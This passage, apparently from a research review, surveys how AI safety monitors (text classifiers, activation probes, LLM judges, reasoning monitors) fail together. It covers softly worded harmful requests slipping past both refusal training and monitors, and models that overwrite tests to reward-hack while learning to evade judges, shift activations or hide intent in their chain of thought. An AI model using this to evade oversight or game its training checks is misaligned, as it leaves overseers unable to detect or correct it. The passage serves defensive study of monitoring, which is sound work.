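Results also depend on how developers combine the monitors. When Karne averaged two monitors' scores instead of letting either one block a request, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed only 133. But this was the only one of the 21 pairs that beat the best single monitor.

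Misses that look nearly independent within the 344 requests can still be strongly correlated across all requests. Karne selected the 344 because soft wording got them past Gemma, so most of them are hard in the same way. Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of all indirect requests and 6% of blunt ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 60% of indirect requests and 1% of blunt ones. Suppose half of all requests were indirect and half blunt, and the two monitors failed independently within each half. Both monitors would miss the same 26% of requests, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 14%. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of shared difficulty for software.

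### The shared cause is how openly a request states the harm

Karne traced the shared misses to how both Gemma and the monitors respond to wording. The study first scored how harmful each request looked in Gemma's activations, using the difference between the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests. One point on this scale is one standard deviation among ordinary harmless requests. Depending on the wording, requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9, and those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5.

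The 344 critical requests scored 3.8 lower in the wording that Gemma answered than in the blunt wording. Latent Guard flags requests that score above 2.1 on this same measure, so softer wording that gets a request past Gemma usually gets it past Latent Guard too.

The text classifiers don't use Gemma's activations, but they have a similar weakness. Karne calculated the average difference in Qwen3Guard's own activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests. Karne then added this difference while Qwen3Guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered, leaving the text unchanged. Adding half of the difference raised the share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 91%, and adding all of it raised the share to 100%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

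Blunt wording alone produced most of this effect. Karne repeated the experiment using the average difference between indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests, and Qwen3Guard still flagged 96%. The classifier seems to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tried this on only one classifier, so the other monitors may miss soft requests for partly different reasons.

A change of wording can therefore defeat refusal training, text classifiers and probes at once, much as a single mutation that gives bacteria more pumps for expelling drugs can protect them against unrelated drugs. The experiment shows that methods acting on weights, activations and text can still depend on the same clue. The parallel is limited because, unlike the bacteria, no model or monitor changed during the experiment.

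### Retraining a monitor to look past the wording

If the monitors fail because they rely on wording, training a monitor on several wordings of the same request should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the rest, keeping the false-positive rate at 1%. The table gives the fine-tuned model's results on 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered and on two kinds of harmless text.

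| Added training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

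When only the harmful requests in the training data came in three wordings, the classifier caught almost all harmful requests but also learned to treat indirect wording as suspicious, which caused false alarms. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false alarms. It also raised the average detection rate on 24 benchmarks unseen in training from 44% to 55%.

Developers often reduce false alarms by adding safe requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, but this did much worse. When Karne added 1,350 of these to the harmful requests in their original wording, the share of indirect harmful requests that the classifier caught fell to 4%. Many of the added examples were indirectly worded, so the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Adding them to the version trained on both kinds of request in three wordings did less damage, but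 removed its gains on the other benchmarks.

The final version in the table caught 23% of attacks that use persuasion, down from 36% before the last change but still more than the original classifier's 8%. Karne found similar benefits from retraining Llama Guard 3. A classifier retrained in this way should complement Gemma's refusal training better, because it catches many more of the requests that Gemma answers.

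### Probes and text classifiers can complement each other

Two AI companies have reported better results from combining probes with monitors that read text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's protections. They set the threshold for each monitor and combination so that it flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

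A probe on Claude's activations performed almost as well as a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of their scores was much better than either alone, whereas combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. Scores from the probe and the text classifier were also less correlated than scores from the two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

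Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe and the text classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well. A lower correlation between scores suggests that two methods miss fewer of the same cases, but it does not measure how often both fail together.

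In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. The two scores together determine whether to block the exchange. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier system that used two text classifiers.

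Finding only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer. At the earlier rate, that many attempts would have turned up 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The drop in compute, to about an eighth, was much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, a shared cause of failure that better classifiers would not remove.

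In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is clearly high or low. It passes the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, but the error bars are wide and overlap.

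Their results for separate kinds of attack show where the two differ:

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that an AI rewrote as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

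The probe was better than Gemini on long inputs and known jailbreaks but worse on conversations and rewritten requests. None of the 16 monitors that Kramár and colleagues compared was best on every kind of input, which is a reason to use more than one. The comparison between the probe and Gemini is not perfectly fair, because the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and Gemini flagged 0.3%.

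Despite their different strengths, both monitors missed rewritten requests most often and gradual conversations second most often. If the five kinds of attack were equally common and the monitors failed independently within each kind, 2.7% of attacks would get past both. This is higher than the 1.9% given by multiplying their average miss rates, so the covariance between their difficulties is positive.

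These findings can be reconciled with Karne's, partly because Anthropic's individual monitors were much better. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's probe alone, while Karne's monitors missed 44% to 93% of the critical requests. When single monitors are that much better, a second one catches enough additional attacks to justify its share of the false-positive budget. Anthropic had also trained its monitors specifically for weapons-related requests.

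Unlike Karne's monitors, which received only the request, Anthropic's also received Claude's answer, so they could catch a softly worded request if the answer stated the harm openly. The Google study's closest counterpart to Karne's soft wording is its set of rewritten requests, on which both the probe and Gemini did worst.

### Whether errors converge as models improve

Many monitors are language models, and developers may hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

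On HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common.

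Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On HELM, they estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60% of the time, rising to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

Models from different companies may be nearly identical. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the models.

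Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Raw agreement would be misleading here, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore built on a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

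similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

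Similarity affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

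These studies measured shared mistakes on exam questions, not shared failures to detect misbehaviour, so they support only a cautious conclusion about monitors. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. Models have improved greatly since these studies, so the amount of agreement may have changed.

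Convergence does not necessarily raise the joint failure rate, because better models also fail less often. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of cases, and the second misses 40% of those the first missed. Together they miss 8%. If a later pair each miss 5%, but the second misses 60% of those the first missed, together they miss 3%. The later pair is safer, but adding its second monitor reduces misses by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the earlier pair.

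## What training against one monitor does to the others

Developers can use a matrix, like the ones microbiologists build for antibiotics, to record how training against one monitor affects the others. Each row is a monitor they train against, and each column is a monitor they test afterwards.

Suppose monitor B catches 60% of a coding model's reward hacks, and the model then learns to evade monitor A. If B now catches 30% of the remaining hacks, the result is cross-resistance. If B still catches 60%, its detection is preserved, and if it catches 80%, the result is collateral sensitivity.

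An entry means little unless some misbehaviour survives the training, because monitor B has nothing to detect in a model that has become honest. It also needs a control model trained for just as long without a penalty, because ordinary training can lower B's readings even without training against A. Researchers have filled in only a few entries, mostly as side results of experiments on other questions.

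### Getting past one judge weakens other judges

The clearest cross-resistance appears in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems where a loophole let it overwrite the tests for its code. The model earned 3 points for a correct solution and lost 3 points whenever an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, flagged its answer.

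In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The researchers then gave the model's answers to three judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, which is 70% to 80% of the training judge's drop. With only three runs, these estimates are very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%), but all three intervals exclude zero.

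All four judges used the same prompt, which may explain part of the shared loss. The researchers also suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. When they used each judge in turn as the training monitor, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about 85% and 86% accurate, so a test on ordinary cases would not have revealed how much they differed as training monitors. The model ended up solving 19.4% of problems when it trained against GLM 5.1 and 12.7% when it trained against Qwen3 235B.

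Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. An answer that compiled earned half a point, and a hack the monitor missed earned 3 more, so against a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy a hack earned 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even after false alarms. Honest work kept this advantage because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. Real monitors' mistakes do have patterns, and a model that learns one monitor's pattern can exploit it against any other monitor that shares it.

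### Changing the text or changing the activations

A model can get past a probe by writing different text or by producing different activations for the same text. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues ran the trained model's answers through both the trained model and the original one. They call the difference between the probe's scores on the two models representation drift.

Suppose the probe gives a typical hack a score of 0.9 before training. After training, the model's new hacks score 0.6 when the original model processes them and 0.3 when the trained model does. The change in text accounts for the fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and representation drift accounts for the fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

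The distinction matters for the matrix because new text can affect every kind of monitor, including judges and text classifiers. Drift cannot affect a monitor that reads only text, but it could weaken other probes. In the runs with a probe penalty, the model changed its text first, and drift followed once hacking was common. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues had mapped these possibilities in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They trained models on programming tasks where a model could pass the tests by writing the expected answers into its code, and penalised it when a deception probe fired. They distinguish four outcomes:

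- Honesty: the model does not deceive.
- Blatant deception: the model deceives and the probe still detects it.
- Obfuscated policy: the model deceives, but in text that the probe scores as honest.
- Obfuscated activations: the model deceives, and its activations have changed so that the probe no longer responds.

The model became honest when both the probe penalty and the penalty for moving away from its original output probabilities were large. Deception detectors can therefore be useful in training, depending on how developers use them.

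Taufeeque and colleagues also found that activations drifted enough to weaken the probe during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe penalty. Without controls, a probe that had gone out of date would look like evidence of cross-resistance.

### Whether a penalty causes the drift

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe penalty should encourage new text but not new activations. Let π(*o*) be the probability that the model writes output *o*, and let *R*(*o*) be the output's score after any penalty. The average score is the sum of π(*o*) × *R*(*o*) over all outputs. A small change to the weights, written Δ, alters it by approximately:

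Σ Δπ(*o*) × *R*(*o*) + Σ π(*o*) × Δ*R*(*o*)

The sum with Δπ covers changes in what the model writes. The sum with Δ*R* covers changes in how the probe scores the same text, which happen when the activations change. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, calculate only the sum with Δπ. They make high-scoring outputs more likely but do not calculate how to change the activations for a given output.

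Wong and colleagues disagree, because an ordinary reward penalty was enough to produce drift in their experiments. The drift was strongest at the layer with the penalised probe and tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the total score, though that correlation was weak (−0.24). An update that makes certain text more likely also changes weights that affect activations, so drift could arise even though training doesn't directly optimise for it.

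The results also depended on how the probe was used. In some runs, Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from the training data, a method they call screening. This eliminated drift for probes, but the model still learned to hack by changing its text. Screening with LLM judges brought no benefit.

Hacking still took over in 4 of 10 runs even when the researchers used correct labels to drop every successful hack from the training data. The remaining data included failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that overwrote them unnecessarily, and the model learned to overwrite tests from these examples.

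Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased the incentive to evade the probe. With a penalty proportional to the probe's score and twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Drift was especially large in collapsed runs trained against probes, averaging −0.62.

Drift can also occur when no hacking takes hold. The researchers fitted a probe to hacks from three earlier runs, then used it as a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, the probe prevented hacking from taking over and there was no drift. In runs with seven new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32. Developers who looked only at behaviour might have kept relying on a probe that no longer worked as before.

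But drift does not always mean that a model is hiding something. In one run, a sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at first, although none was a hack. Drift then cut the flags to almost zero, which made the probe more accurate on that run's answers. Developers would have to test a probe on known misbehaviour to tell whether it has weakened or only raises fewer false alarms.

### A faint sign of collateral sensitivity

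Wong and colleagues had fitted probes to the same data at five of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, but the penalty used only the probe at layer 22. After training, the same text scored much lower at layer 22 and somewhat lower at layer 18. Its score did not change at layer 9 and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

The rise at the later layers is the closest any of these experiments comes to collateral sensitivity, but it probably isn't an example of it. Drift measures how scores change for the same text, but the model had also changed what it wrote. If the new text lowered the layer 35 probe's score from 0.8 to 0.6, and drift raised it back to 0.65, the probe would still detect hacks less well than before training. Scores for honest answers might also have risen, in which case the probe would be no better at telling hacks from honest answers.

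The timing also doesn't fit the idea that escaping the layer 22 probe made the model easier to detect at layer 35. In the one run shown in detail, the layer 35 score rose at the start of training and fell back when drift began at layer 22. If the escape had caused the rise, the two should have happened together.

The result suggests that the drift is fairly local. Developers who train against a probe at one layer may be able to keep probes at distant layers for checking, as long as the model's new text does not evade those probes too.

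### Frozen probes and probes that keep learning

Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tools developers need to check it. The risk with probes may depend on whether they stay the same during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes updated after each change to the model.

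The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which never had refusal training, and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses harmful requests. Unlike in the reinforcement learning experiments, training calculated directly how each weight affected the probe's score. Each token (a word or word fragment) added a loss of max(0, 1 + *z*), where *z* is the probe's score and is positive for harmful text. The loss reached zero only when the probe rated every token as harmless, with a score of −1 or lower. A separate penalty limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

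With frozen probes, the loss went to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Training had moved the models' activations across the probe's fixed boundary without changing their behaviour much.

Updated probes worked much better. After each change to the model, the researchers trained the probes further on the same labelled examples, so that their decision boundaries kept up with the changing activations. The models became considerably less harmful with little loss of general ability. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

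The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives these probes' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Updated probes used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Several non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

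Detection hardly changed, so this is not collateral sensitivity. Most of these models also did not escape in the usual sense, because their behaviour improved. The frozen probes are a better test because much of the harmful behaviour persisted. According to the researchers, newly fitted probes could still recover harmfulness in that case, which suggests that a model can evade one probe while others can still detect the harmfulness.

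That conclusion needs some caution because the new probes' scores in the table come from held-out examples of the same labelled text used to fit them. The scores show that the trained models still represent harmful and harmless text differently, but not how many of a model's own remaining harmful answers a probe would catch, which is what an entry in the matrix should measure.

A new probe also differs from an existing second monitor. It resembles a drug redesigned for a resistant strain, and fitting it requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour. Developers may have such examples for harmful requests but not for a kind of deception they have never seen.

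In the versions selected for further tests, the models that became less harmful explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses. Many responses, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Results were better in the honesty experiment, where models gave coherent answers that challenged false premises.

The models trained against updated probes were more resistant to one attack. A standard method for removing a model's tendency to refuse raised the ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed their scores by between −0.03 and +0.07. An attack that undoes refusal training may therefore leave probe training largely intact.

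### From a text classifier to a probe

Training against a monitor that reads only text can also affect probes, even though the training doesn't use their scores. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. For each of 10,000 toxic comments, the model wrote five replies, and either a text classifier or one or more probes picked the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusted the model's weights to make the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one.

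Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. After training, the researchers measured how well two kinds of probe detected toxicity: held-out probes, which they had fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
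| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes were less accurate after training against the text classifier than after training against probes. New probes also did worse, so the problem was not just that the old ones were out of date. This looks like cross-resistance between two types of monitor, so developers who train only against text to protect their probes may still make them less accurate.

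Another possible explanation is that the model learned to exploit the mistakes of the text classifier, which both picked the replies and supplied the labels for measuring toxicity. Some labels would then be wrong, and an accurate probe would appear to fail whenever it disagreed with them. The study is also small. It used one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies.

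Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probes preserves detection because the model must learn to distinguish the replies that the probe labels as preferred from those it labels as rejected. Another possible reason is that the original model wrote all the replies before training began. Training never rewarded the model for a new reply that got past the probe, so the model had little chance to discover one.

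The advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a probe's score directly to the loss. Held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.947 after training with one probe and 0.957 after training with none. For new probes, the figures were 0.973 and 0.958. These differences are small, go in opposite directions and come from a single seed, so they are too weak to count as evidence of cross-resistance or collateral sensitivity.

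The probe's design could also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which probes that combine information from a whole response resisted evasion better than standard linear probes. But Wong and colleagues used a probe of this kind, and their model still learned to evade it.

### Rewards from a frozen copy of the model

One way to avoid rewarding drift is to read the activations of a different model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Two probes located doubtful claims in the model's answers, and the model then chose whether to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and their scores became part of the reward.

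The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's own activations could therefore affect its reward only by changing what it wrote.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from its corrections, and 35 from placing those corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made the text that followed more accurate.

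Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses to each doubtful claim. The success rates were almost the same whether they ran the probes on the trained model or the frozen copy, but they checked only one training run.

Detection was preserved, but the model had not learned to evade the probes, so the experiment gives little evidence about what would happen if it did. The researchers caution that more training might change the result. The probes that located doubtful claims are a more interesting test, because the model never trained against them. They caught 56% to 61% of the false claims in the trained model, but we can't tell whether training weakened them without the equivalent figures for the original model.

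### When pressure on the answer changes the reasoning

Many recent models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A monitor that reads this passage may detect a plan to cheat that is hard to recognise in the finished code. The matrix therefore also includes an entry for whether developers can train on the answer without affecting the reasoning.

Training against a model's reasoning can make that reasoning useless for monitoring. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor detected reward hacking in its reasoning. After enough training, the model still hacked often, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to.

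Drori, Marks and colleagues showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) that an obvious remedy, penalising only the answer, can also make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may generalise and write innocent-looking reasoning too. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to answers that score well, reinforcement learning will make that reasoning more common, even though no monitor reads it.

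Pressure on a model's reasoning can be even less direct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that people who rate a model's answers may also see its reasoning. A reward model trained on their preferences can then put pressure on the reasoning, even if it scores only answers.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also found that reasoning can become obfuscated without any penalty on it. Their theory helps explain when escaping one reasoning monitor should defeat the others. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, and *Y* whether the answer is a hack. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the reasoning reveals about *Y* beyond what the prompt reveals. If δ is the most that reading the reasoning can add to a monitor's accuracy, then:

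δ ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

If the mutual information is 0.005, for example, the reasoning improves an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the reasoning doesn't improve any monitor's accuracy. A model that removes the relevant information from its reasoning therefore defeats every monitor that relies on that reasoning, which is complete cross-resistance. If the information is still there but one monitor misreads it, a better monitor may recover it.

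Ordinary training can make a model's reasoning more informative to monitors. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found this effect early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect depended strongly on the training data, and better performance on the tasks did not reliably bring more informative reasoning.

### Restoring what a monitor has lost

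Further training can make obfuscated reasoning informative again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to reward hack while evading a reasoning monitor. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict, without using any monitor's verdict.

For each prompt, the model wrote several pairs of reasoning and output. The researchers compared the probability of each output given its own reasoning with its average probability across all the reasoning for that prompt. The reward was zero if the output was equally likely whatever the reasoning, and high if it was much more likely after its own reasoning. They also limited how much the model could change the outputs that followed from a given piece of reasoning, so that it could not easily invent a private code.

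| Training | Responses that hacked | Correct solutions | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of responses to 17%, mostly because the model hacked less often. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of hacks, undetected hacks would have fallen to 26% of responses. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, so the recovery was partial.

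The same method partly repaired damage from a different kind of training. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning, a judge's rating of how complete and readable the reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. Further training with the method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

In models whose reasoning had not deteriorated, the method also helped both reasoning monitors and activation probes predict unsafe behaviour. Making one source of evidence more informative can therefore help a monitor that uses a different source. This is not collateral sensitivity either, because the improvement came from training for informative reasoning, not from the model learning to evade a monitor.

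### What the matrix contains so far

The table brings together the entries that these experiments fill at least partly.

| Trained against | Tested afterwards | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Three other judges | Qwen3-4B, coding | Cross-resistance |
| Probe at layer 22 | Probes at four other layers | Qwen3-4B, coding | For the same text, lower score at one layer, no change at one, slight rise at two |
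| Frozen probe | New probes | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, harmful requests | Detection preserved, though harmful answers persisted |
| Updated probes | New probes | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-14B, harmfulness or honesty | Detection preserved, and behaviour improved |
| Text classifier | Held-out and new probes | Gemma-3-1B, toxicity | Possible cross-resistance |
| Probes, through DPO | Held-out and new probes | Gemma-3-1B, toxicity | Detection remained high |
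| Probes on a frozen copy | The same probes on the trained model | Gemma-3-12B-IT, false claims | Detection preserved |
| Monitor of answers | Monitor of reasoning | Drori and colleagues' experiments | Cross-resistance can occur |

None of these is a convincing case of collateral sensitivity, because escaping the monitor never clearly made the remaining misbehaviour easier to detect. The favourable results mostly show that a property remained detectable, which is useful but does not penalise evasion.

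The experiments cover too few pairs of monitors to rule out collateral sensitivity. In the bacteria Lázár and colleagues tested, at least 35% of drug pairs showed it in one direction or the other. If 35% of monitor pairs did too, a test of five unrelated pairs would still find no case about 12% of the time.

These experiments include no results on whether a text judge gets better or worse at detecting hacks after a model has escaped a probe, or on what happens to probes after a model has escaped a reasoning monitor. The only evidence on how training against a text monitor affects probes comes from the small toxicity study. No pair of different monitor types has results in both directions, so we can't tell whether the sensitivity is reciprocal, even where a one-way effect is strong.

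*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses part of a design that would suit an experiment on escape. It trains three models to produce more informative reasoning, using reinforcement learning with one fixed model as the judge, and then tests them with three other monitors. An experiment on escape would likewise need to train and test with different monitors, and it would need controls and enough remaining misbehaviour to measure.

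Such an experiment need not take much compute. Ten training runs against each of four monitors, plus ten without a penalty, would make 50 runs and fill 12 entries. Each of Wong and colleagues' runs took 8 to 12 GPU-hours, so 50 similar runs would take 400 to 600. Some runs would probably produce honest models or useless answers, so researchers might need more than 50 to measure every entry.

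## Experiments that combine interventions in one model

To learn what two training interventions do together, researchers have to train a model with both, because the second acts on weights that the first has already changed. Two monitors that read the same outputs don't affect each other, so researchers can measure their joint failure rate by running both on one model.

### Four versions of the same model

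A proper test compares four versions of one model on the same cases: one with no intervention, one with intervention A, one with intervention B, and one with both.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of cases with neither intervention, 20% with A alone, and 10% with B alone. A therefore halves the rate, and B reduces it to a quarter of its original value. If the two effects are independent, the model with both should misbehave in 40% × 1/2 × 1/4 = 5% of cases.

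| Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | Independence: A halves the failures whether or not B is present |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Redundancy: A adds nothing to B |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 16% | Interference: adding A makes B less effective |

A result between 5% and 10% would mean that the interventions partly overlap, and a result below 5% would correspond to drug synergy.

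Leaving out one version of the model can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the redundancy row, a researcher who didn't test B on its own would see failures fall from 20% to 10% when B was added to A, and might credit the combination for a result that B achieves on its own.

The test also needs several training runs of each version, since runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results. It should record how well each version does ordinary work and how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests.

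### Filtering the training data and disrupting activations

The experiment closest to combination therapy compared all four versions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop open-weight models from helping with biological weapons. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred training steps.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their first intervention filtered the pretraining data so that the model would never learn the relevant biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to put back flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the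 computation used to train the model.

The second intervention, circuit-breaking, starts from a finished model. It trains the model to keep its usual activations on harmless text but produce very different ones on harmful text, which disrupts how it processes the harmful text. Circuit-breaking changes the weights to alter the activations, so it falls between a training intervention and an interpretability intervention.

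The researchers measured the models' knowledge of biology with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of material that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Pressure on the model | Filtering | Circuit-breaking | Both |
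|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on related text | Resisted | Failed early | Resisted |
| Further training on unrelated text | Resisted | Failed early | Resisted |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Resisted | Resisted |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Partly resisted | Resisted better | Resisted best |
| Further training, with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Circuit-breaking soon stopped working even when the extra training text had nothing to do with biology.

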